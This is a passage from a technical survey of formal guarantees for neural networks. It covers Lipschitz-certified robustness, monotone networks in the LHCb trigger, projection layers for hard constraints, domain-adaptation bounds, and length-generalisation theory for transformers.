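The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but the software that computes the radius rounds its numbers. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier declared a model robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the certified percentage allows. A common method for estimating the spectral norm approaches it from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Underestimating the norm by 1% in each of 32 layers would inflate the radius by more than a third.

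### Why certified networks are less accurate

On ImageNet, the constrained networks lose more than 20 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. The BRONet paper attributes this loss to limited capacity. In its experiments, a training term that rewards larger margins did not produce them, even when it was strengthened. The paper concludes that Lipschitz networks cannot learn large margins.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that constraining a network's Lipschitz constant to 1 does not limit which classifiers it can represent. Dividing all the scores of an unconstrained network by its Lipschitz constant gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and exactly the same predictions. Their constrained network also reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, so it can memorise as well as ordinary networks.

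Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the lost accuracy to the loss function. The logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x))), where τ is a scaling factor that most software sets to 1. A constrained network can only produce small scores. With τ = 1, an image correctly classified with a score of 0.35 still has a loss of 0.53, compared with 0.69 for a score of zero. Training can therefore reduce the loss by raising scores that are already correct instead of fixing mistakes. With τ = 20, the loss on the same image is about 0.001, and nearly all of the remaining loss comes from errors. After adjusting such settings, they reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network. Very small values of τ make training maximise the average margin, and they proved that the resulting classifier can have an error close to 50% even when the two classes do not overlap.

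Dividing a network's scores by a large constant preserves its predictions, and therefore its ordinary accuracy, but it also shrinks the margins, so the certified radii become tiny and certified accuracy suffers. Large radii require a function that stays far from zero on both classes, and a particular architecture may be too small to represent one. Theorists have shown that some constrained architectures can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but according to Brau and colleagues, these results cover only functions with a single output.

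A lack of data may also be responsible. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any number of training examples, there are problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can learn one that is both accurate and robust. In these problems, the sign of one input coordinate always equals the label, but a small change to the input can flip it. The signs of the other coordinates also determine the label, and small changes can't flip them. However, the rule that relates them to the label is too complicated to learn from the available examples.

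Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that certified accuracy depends on both training data and network size. On CIFAR-10 without artificial images, enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million weights raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding artificial images to the larger network's training set raised its certified accuracy at that radius to 54.9%. On 400 ImageNet classes, a network four times as wide had a certified accuracy of 30.0% at a radius of 1, up from 22.9%. These results are evidence against a fixed limit on what constrained networks can represent, but they don't show that better training alone would close the gap.

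### Verifiers and randomised smoothing

A *verifier* is a separate program that takes a trained network, an input and a radius, and tries to prove that the prediction stays the same for every input within that radius. It can check networks that were not designed to be verified, but it does not make them more robust. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so many tools use approximations that sometimes fail to prove a true result. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams took part and that the competition had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks.

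Networks trained with verification in mind can achieve higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt against some kinds of change. The BRONet paper lists one with 62.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when every colour value may change by up to two levels, and 79.8% ordinary accuracy. A Euclidean certificate would need a radius of about 111/255 to cover all those changes, and LipNeXt certifies at most 55.8% of images at that radius.

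*Randomised smoothing* adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs any existing classifier on each copy and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two leading classes have vote shares p and q, the certified radius is (σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q)), where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 99% and 1%, the radius is 1.16. The certificate covers the voting procedure, not the original classifier, and has a small chance of being wrong because the shares are estimated from a sample. According to Hu and colleagues, certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the classifier.

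### A stable answer can be wrong

A certificate of this kind guarantees that the network makes the same prediction for every image within the radius, even if that prediction is wrong.

Stability can even cause errors. Suppose an early tumour changes four pixels of a scan by 0.1 each, so that the scans with and without the tumour are 0.2 apart. If a network correctly labels the healthy scan with a certified radius of 0.25, it must also label the scan with the tumour as healthy. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls this an *invariance adversarial example*, because the classifier's answer stays the same when the correct label changes. Choosing a safe radius therefore requires knowing how far apart inputs with different correct labels are, which may be unknown in medicine.

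### Outputs that can only rise

A credit score that never falls when only income rises is *monotone* in income. The oldest way to guarantee this is to make every weight non-negative and use an activation function that never decreases. A higher income then never lowers the value of any unit, so it never lowers the score. The exception is that inputs allowed to raise or lower the score can have first-layer weights of any sign.

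With ReLU, this design always produces a convex network, as *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains. The network's slope can increase but never decrease, so it cannot represent a score that rises with income and then levels off. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that making the weights non-positive removes this limitation. With an even number of layers, the sign reversals cancel, so the output still rises with the input. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a weight of −1 in both layers, rises until x reaches 1 and is flat from there. Four such layers are enough to approximate any monotone function, but they can be hard to train because the constraint makes a network more sensitive to its starting weights.

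Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, get monotonicity from a Lipschitz constraint instead. Their network is

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the inputs in which f must be monotone)

where g is a network whose slope in each input lies between −λ and λ. Adding λ moves the slope to between 0 and 2λ, so f can never fall. The limit on g has to apply to each input separately. A Euclidean limit would link the slopes, so that if g fell as steeply as possible in one input it would have to be flat in all the others. The sum f could then never be flat in two monotone inputs at once. With GroupSort activations, f can approximate every monotone function whose slopes stay below 2λ, and the designer can choose λ.

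### Monotone networks at the Large Hadron Collider

Nolte and colleagues developed this design for LHCb, an experiment at CERN that studies particles containing heavy quarks. The detector observes about 30 million collision events per second but can store only a small fraction of them, which software called the *trigger* selects. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (2023) stresses that discarded events are permanently lost.

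One part of the trigger looks for particles that contain a beauty quark. These typically fly about a centimetre before they decay, so the tracks of their decay products point back to a place away from the original collision. Unusual events are the most interesting, but measurement faults also produce some, which the training data label as background. *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (2023) reports that a conventional network learned to reject the region with large displacements, including the real particles there. The physicists therefore required the network's output to rise with two inputs, the lowest sideways momentum among the tracks and a measure of how clearly the tracks miss the collision point. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that the new networks outperform the decision trees used before.

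The guarantee held, but many of the physicists' measurements also need a trigger that does not disfavour particles with long lifetimes. The network does not receive the lifetime as an input, so no constraint can make the output monotone in it, and the two constrained inputs are only correlated with it. *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that arose when the average number of visible collisions per beam crossing rose from 1.1 to 5.3. The software sometimes combined tracks from different collisions into one false candidate with a long apparent lifetime, and the network learned to penalise long lifetimes.

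In simulated decays with lifetimes above four picoseconds, the share of three-track candidates that the trigger kept fell by about 2.2 percentage points per extra picosecond. The hard constraint could not rule out this dependence on lifetime, so Albrecht and colleagues added a soft bias against it, in the form of a penalty in the training loss. This reduced the fall to about 0.7 points per picosecond, with an uncertainty nearly as large.

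Work at LHCb also shows that limiting a network's sensitivity need not reduce its accuracy on a simple task. In *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe networks of about 500 weights that identify muons and electrons. They set the Lipschitz constant to the smallest value that did not reduce performance on validation data. In simulations, the networks did as well as otherwise identical ones that were effectively unconstrained. When the simulation displaced two muon detectors by 20 millimetres in opposite directions, the constrained network kept 83% of muons and the unconstrained one kept 75%. A tighter limit would have made the networks more robust to such large distortions but less accurate in normal conditions.

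### Projecting outputs onto a permitted set

A designer can also constrain the output directly. Suppose a network sets the power of two generators, and the line they share can carry at most 6 megawatts. If the network outputs 3 and 5, a final layer can replace them with the closest permitted pair, which is 2 and 4. In general, for a constraint a · z ≤ b on the output z, the layer subtracts

a · max(0, a · z − b) / ‖a‖²

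and so leaves an output that already satisfies the constraint alone. Training can adjust the network through this layer because the formula has a usable gradient.

*HardNet* (2024) extends the method to several constraints, written A(x)z ≤ b(x), that may depend on the input. It corrects an output that violates a constraint by moving it parallel to the boundaries of the constraints it already meets. The paper proves that the network can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the constraints.

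*End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) justifies projecting outputs onto a *convex* set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Moving two outputs to their closest permitted points never increases the distance between them. If the correct answer is permitted, projection leaves it in place, so the projected output is at least as close to it as the original was. In the generator example, if the best setting is 2.5 and 3.5, the projection reduces the distance from 1.58 to 0.71. This is a rare case in which a constraint provably cannot hurt accuracy, but only if the constraint is true. If the line can actually carry 9 megawatts, the layer will turn some correct outputs into wrong ones.

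The designer has to know the permitted set for every input before training. This is reasonable for a power limit or a conservation law, but less so when the set depends on unknown facts. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) describes a use in control engineering, where the projection changes a learned model of a moving system so that V, a quantity similar to energy, always shrinks at a set rate. This makes the model settle instead of diverging. The guarantee applies to the learned model, so the real machine may still be unstable if it behaves differently.

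### Transformers and language models

Standard transformers have no Lipschitz constant. Their attention layers average information from different tokens, using weights that depend on products of pairs of token vectors. Doubling every vector quadruples those products, so the effect of a small change can grow without limit as the vectors get longer. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) cites a result that attention has a Lipschitz constant if the vectors have bounded length, but that this constant grows with the square root of the number of tokens. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the square root contributes a factor of 100 in each attention layer.

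In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the attention formula, removed the normalisation layers and limited the weights throughout training. Their model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens in web text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to raise the upper limit on the constant to 10²⁶⁴, which makes any certified radius meaninglessly small. The true constant may be much lower, but nobody has proved this. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the network was operating far from the worst case that the bound allows for.

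*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) presents a transformer whose output provably changes by no more than the token being processed does, as long as the context stays fixed. The effect of changing the context has a separate finite bound. For images, *LipShiFT* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 28.1% at a radius of 36/255 for a shift-based vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, compared with 2.3% for an earlier transformer. LipNeXt, which has no attention, reached 35.0%. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

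For text, it is also unclear which changes should count as small. Replacing one word changes its vector by a large amount, so a Euclidean radius has no obvious meaning. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and others that measures distance by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and certifies that a text classifier's answer stays the same for up to a certain number of these edits. But a single edit, such as adding "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a model that ignored it would give a stable but wrong answer. A projection layer does not solve the problem either, because it needs the permitted outputs as explicit inequalities, and nobody knows how to write truthfulness in that form.

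## When new data come from a different distribution

Bounds on the error rate assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Under *distribution shift*, when the two distributions differ, such a bound may be false, and neither more data from the old distribution nor a tighter proof will fix it. A constraint that holds for every input is unaffected by the shift.

### Two models with the same bound

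Suppose the hospital that supplied scans for the tumour software examined all its cancer patients on one machine and all its healthy patients on another, and the first machine leaves a small mark in the corner of each image. One model classifies scans by the tissue, and another uses only the mark. Both classify all the training scans and all fresh scans from that hospital correctly. If the two models also have equally long descriptions, the finite-class, description-length and test-set bounds give them the same guarantee.

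At a second hospital, the machine that leaves the mark is used for the healthy patients. The model that relies on the mark therefore misclassifies every scan there, while the model that relies on tissue still classifies them all correctly.

Both models fit the training data equally well, so only inductive bias determines which one training returns. A preference for simple functions, which tightens bounds when the distribution stays the same, could do harm here, because a mark in the corner is probably easier to describe than a tumour. Unlabelled scans from the second hospital would reveal that the two models disagree, but it would take a label for one of those scans to show which model is right.

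### The domain-adaptation bound

Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the classical bound for this situation in 2010. It calls the training distribution the *source* and the new one the *target*. For every function h in the hypothesis class,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

D measures how much the source and target distributions differ, based on disagreements between functions in the class. Each pair of functions has some probability of disagreeing on a source input and some probability of disagreeing on a target input. D is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all pairs. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single function in the class achieves.

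To prove the bound, let h* be the function that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a target input, then either h* is wrong too or the two functions disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most D higher on target inputs than on source inputs, and they can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these probabilities gives the bound.

Labelled source data are enough to estimate the first term, and unlabelled inputs from both distributions are in principle enough to estimate D, but estimating λ requires labels from the target. In the hospital example, the tissue model and the mark model never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target, so D is 1 and the bound is vacuous, as it should be for the mark model. If the second hospital's scans were instead identical to the first's but its doctors recorded the labels the other way round, D would be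 0. Every function's source and target errors would add up to 1, so λ would be 1, and unlabelled scans could not reveal the problem. Dropping λ from the bound therefore means assuming that some function in the class does well in both hospitals.

For a large network, D can't be usefully estimated from samples either. A network that can memorise random labels can output "no" on every sampled source input and "yes" on every sampled target input, while another setting of its weights outputs "no" on all of them. The estimate of D is then 1 even if the two distributions are identical.

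### Certificates that use labels from the new distribution

Two of the recent certificates come with results for shifted data, and both depend on new labels. Zhu and colleagues, who certify language models tuned by reinforcement learning, prove a separate theorem for prompts from a new domain. It requires a program that can check answers there and a model chosen without looking at the new prompts. With m′ prompts and n′ answers to each, the accuracy in the new domain is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

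measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n′) · √( ln(2/δ) / 2m′ )

The bound no longer depends on the length of the model's description, because training did not use these prompts. It is now the test-set bound with a small correction for the randomness of the answers.

Zhu and colleagues applied it to all twelve ways of training in one of their four domains and testing in another. In nine cases, the guaranteed accuracy was above the base model's measured accuracy. After training on mathematics, it was higher than the base model's in every other domain, by as much as 25.9 points for general knowledge. After training on database queries, the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics was 4.0 points below the base model's. No student trained in another domain had a guaranteed accuracy of 13% or more on database queries. Testing in the new domains revealed these asymmetries, which the bounds for the original domains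 did not indicate.

Göring and colleagues report a bound of 43.0% on ImageNet-V2 for the nearest-neighbour rule built on features from DINOv2-L, and say that their certificate "extends to distribution shift". ImageNet-V2 is a later collection of 10,000 photographs in the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, on which classifiers usually do worse. The experiment used 80% of the labelled ImageNet-V2 images as the possible neighbours and tested the rule on the other 20%. The training and test examples therefore came from the same distribution, so the bound is an ordinary held-out bound for that distribution and does not show that a guarantee computed on ImageNet carries over to ImageNet-V2.

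The bound is 5.5 points above the measured error on ImageNet-V2, compared with 2.2 on ImageNet. Göring and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the harder setting, but sample size explains it better. With 2,000 test images and the measured error of 37.5%, their formula gives almost exactly the 43.0% bound. With 10,000 test images, as on ImageNet, the same error would give a bound of about 40.1%, a gap of about 2.6 points. The rise in measured error from 20.9% to 37.5% may not be entirely due to the new photographs either, because the rule had about eight labelled neighbours per class instead of 40.

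### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

Restricting the model class can sometimes support a claim about performance on inputs unlike any in the training data. The clearest case is *length generalisation*, where a transformer trained on short inputs also gives correct answers on longer ones.

Transformers generalize to inputs longer than those they were trained on for some tasks, but fail on others that look just as easy. In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that success depends on whether a short program in a restricted programming language can solve the task. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, using a language called *C-RASP* (short for "counting RASP", after RASP, an earlier language for describing what transformers compute).

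A C-RASP program reads a string from left to right. At each position it can check which symbol is there, count how many positions so far meet a condition, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and" and "not". To decide whether a string contains more a's than b's, a program counts both and compares the totals at the last position. To detect the sequence "ab", it marks every b whose left neighbour is an a and checks whether there is at least one mark.

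The second program needs some information about position. Huang and colleagues allow two kinds of positional condition. A *local* condition refers to positions within a fixed distance, such as the left neighbour, and a *periodic* condition refers to a repeating pattern, such as every second position. A program cannot refer to the position half the string's length back, because that distance changes with the length of the input.

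### The idealised learner

The theorem concerns a learner that picks a new transformer for each context length n. The transformer must give the correct output on every input of length up to n/2. Among all transformers that do, the learner picks one whose regulariser value is within 1/n of the minimum. The regulariser adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, and several measures of the size of the weights. It also includes a penalty, summed over all distances, on attention that depends on the distance between two positions. Without this penalty, distances that never occur in training could have arbitrary effects on longer inputs.

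If a C-RASP program with local and periodic conditions solves the task, then beyond some length N₀ every transformer the learner picks is correct on inputs up to its full context length n, which is twice the length it was fitted on. The proof first shows that a single idealised transformer, which accepts inputs of any length, can run the program. The learner therefore never needs a regulariser value above some fixed bound, and only finitely many algorithms stay within that bound. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough to expose all of these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

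Restricting the learner to C-RASP would not by itself guarantee generalisation to longer strings. A C-RASP program can also count the whole string, so it can compare a's with b's correctly up to length 50 and reverse its answer for anything longer. It agrees with the right program on every training string of up to 50 symbols. There is another such program for length 51, and so on. The regulariser eventually rules these programs out, because only finitely many of them have a regulariser value below any fixed bound. The guarantee therefore depends on both a hard constraint and a soft bias, and it holds only once the training inputs are long enough.

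### Experiments and failures

Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalized to longer strings on the 13 and failed on the other four. Results on eight algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern. However, they chose the training settings partly by performance on lengths up to 100, so inputs longer than those in the training data influenced the outcome.

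A later study, *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), trained transformers on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Regardless of the random starting weights, accuracy stayed high for languages in C-RASP and fell as strings got longer for the other languages.

In the experiments, transformers extended to longer inputs when copying strings without repeated symbols, but did badly when repeats were allowed. To copy "cat", a transformer can look up the letter it has just written and output the letter that followed it in the original, so after "c" comes "a". This rule works at any length if no symbol repeats, and a C-RASP program can express it. It fails on "baby", because "b" is followed once by "a" and once by "y".

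Huang and colleagues also prove that no program of the permitted kind copies arbitrary strings. They imagine splitting an input of 2N symbols between two people, and show that the second person needs only about C · log N bits from the first to compute the idealised transformer's activations on the second half, where C does not depend on N. Copying a string of N arbitrary symbols needs a number of bits proportional to N, which exceeds C · log N once N is large enough. The same argument rules out a program that adds numbers with arbitrarily many digits.

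Some of the failures occur on surprisingly simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of a given symbol. Another task is deciding whether the last symbol, ignoring any "e", was a "b", which requires remembering only one symbol. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) links failure on this second task to the persistent errors that transformers make on FlipFlop, a similar memory test. A transformer can represent a solution to such tasks for inputs of limited length, so low training error doesn't show that it will succeed on longer ones.

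The half of the prediction about tasks outside C-RASP rests mainly on experiments. The theorem does not imply that these tasks must fail when the test inputs are only twice as long as the training inputs.

### How long the training strings must be

The theorem guarantees that a sufficient length N₀ exists but doesn't give its value. Three later papers investigate how large it is: *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025), *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026). All three assume that the learner matches the target on every string up to the training length. The table omits constant factors except in the first row, which is exact.

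| Class of functions | Training length that suffices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata with c states | 2c − 2 | Chen and colleagues |
| Restricted one-layer C-RASP, constants up to T | T² | Chen and colleagues |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP with K heads | T to a power that grows with K | Chen and colleagues |
| One-layer idealised transformers | the larger of 2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε² | Izzo and colleagues |
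| Transformers with fixed precision throughout | exponential in the size of the model | Yang and colleagues |
| All of C-RASP, from two layers up | no computable length | Yang and colleagues |

In the formula by Izzo and colleagues, p is the precision in bits, γ the smallest gap between two different attention scores, L a measure of the size of the weights, Δ the period of the positional pattern, S the number of different symbols, τ the reach of the local conditions and ε the permitted error. They prove that for any long input there is a short one on which the learned and the true transformer each behave almost as they do on the long one, so agreement on short inputs carries over to long ones. The formula's value is far too large for practical use. With 26 letters, S⁶ alone is about 309 million, and with GPT-2's vocabulary it is about 10²⁸.

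The last row of the table follows from the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. For any such equation, there is a C-RASP program that accepts only strings whose symbol counts encode a solution, so it accepts nothing if the equation has none. A formula for the sufficient training length would let a computer decide whether a solution exists by running the program on every string up to that length, so no such formula exists. This doesn't contradict the finite lengths found by Chen and colleagues, whose two-layer class leaves out constant thresholds such as "at most four more a's than b's".

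With fixed precision, the required training length is computable but can still be very long. A one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly those strings that contain at least 2ᵖ a's. Training data without such a string cannot distinguish this transformer from one that rejects everything. With 16 bits of precision, the string must have at least 65,536 symbols.

These are worst cases, and comparing a's with b's needs much less. But Yang and colleagues think they may help explain why length generalisation is only partial in practice, extending from 50 symbols to 150, or from 40 to 500, before accuracy falls. They also note that making models larger does not solve the problem. In a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and others, models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers, but none could add 20-digit ones.

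### Longer strings or more strings

Real training sets contain only a sample of the possible strings. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, take this into account for transformers with fixed precision and no information about position. One of their learners draws random weights until they fit the training set, as in the work of Buzaglo and colleagues. If it trains on N random strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of s symbols, then with high probability its error at every greater length is at most

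( s / (s − 1) ) · B / ( N · a )

Here B measures the complexity of the task and the network, and a is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with success probability 1/s. The number C comes from comparing the learned transformer with the true one. Transformers of this kind can record that something new has occurred in the string but can never erase that record, so the comparison moves forward through at most C stages. Each random symbol advances it with probability at least 1/s until it reaches a final stage. A string that is too short may end before the two transformers disagree.

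With two symbols and C = 20, *a* is about one in a million for strings of length 20 and 0.56 for strings of length 40. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 590,000. Lengthening the strings further hardly helps, because *a* cannot exceed 1.

Experiments with ordinary transformers trained by Adam broadly agree with the theory. In one task, the network had to detect whether all 15 symbols of an alphabet had appeared in a string, and it was tested on strings five times as long as those in training. For the same total number of training symbols, fewer but longer strings could give much better accuracy than many short ones. More complex tasks needed more and longer training strings, but the size of the trained network mattered less than the theory suggests. Henry and colleagues say that the constants in their theory are still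 too large to give realistic numbers for a specific model.

### What separates the theorem from a trained language model

The theorem by Huang and colleagues would apply to a language model only if all of the following held:

- The task is a single fixed function that a transformer of the idealised kind computes exactly at every length. Nobody has shown this for predicting text or answering questions.
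- Training covers every possible input up to the training length, with no wrong labels. For strings of two symbols and lengths up to 50, that is about two quadrillion inputs.
- The network fits all of them perfectly and comes close to the lowest possible value of the regulariser. Gradient descent guarantees neither, and standard training does not use this regulariser, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights tend to keep the positional part of it small in wide networks.
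- The developer trains a whole sequence of networks with ever longer contexts and no limit on width. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the guarantee as the convergence of such a sequence to one algorithm. It says nothing about any particular network before N₀.
- The network receives either no information about position or a learned vector for each position, and uses it in the same way wherever the task appears in the context. Many current language models encode position by rotating the token vectors, which the theorem does not cover.
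- Attention scores grow with the logarithm of the input length and have fixed precision, while the other calculations are exact.

The bound by Henry and colleagues does not require every possible input or an infinite sequence of networks, but it assumes random training strings, a perfect fit, fixed precision in every calculation and, in its sharper form, a learner that guesses weights instead of using gradient descent. For now, C-RASP is most useful for anticipating failures. If no C-RASP program exists for a task, a developer has good reason to expect errors on long inputs, even if the model does well on short ones.

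### Shifts that a built-in symmetry covers

Exact invariance offers a second, narrower way to carry a guarantee to new data. Suppose a classifier gives the same answer when a scan is turned by 90 degrees, and the correct label doesn't change either. The classifier is then right about the turned scan exactly when it is right about the original. A certificate of 5% error on upright scans therefore also holds, without new labels, for a hospital that stores the same kind of scans sideways. The argument doesn't assume an idealised learner, but it does require the network to be exactly invariant. Data augmentation doesn't ensure this, and many convolutional networks are not exactly invariant to shifts. The change in the data must also consist entirely of transformations that the designer built in, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a new scanner that alters the contrast or a hospital with different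 patients.
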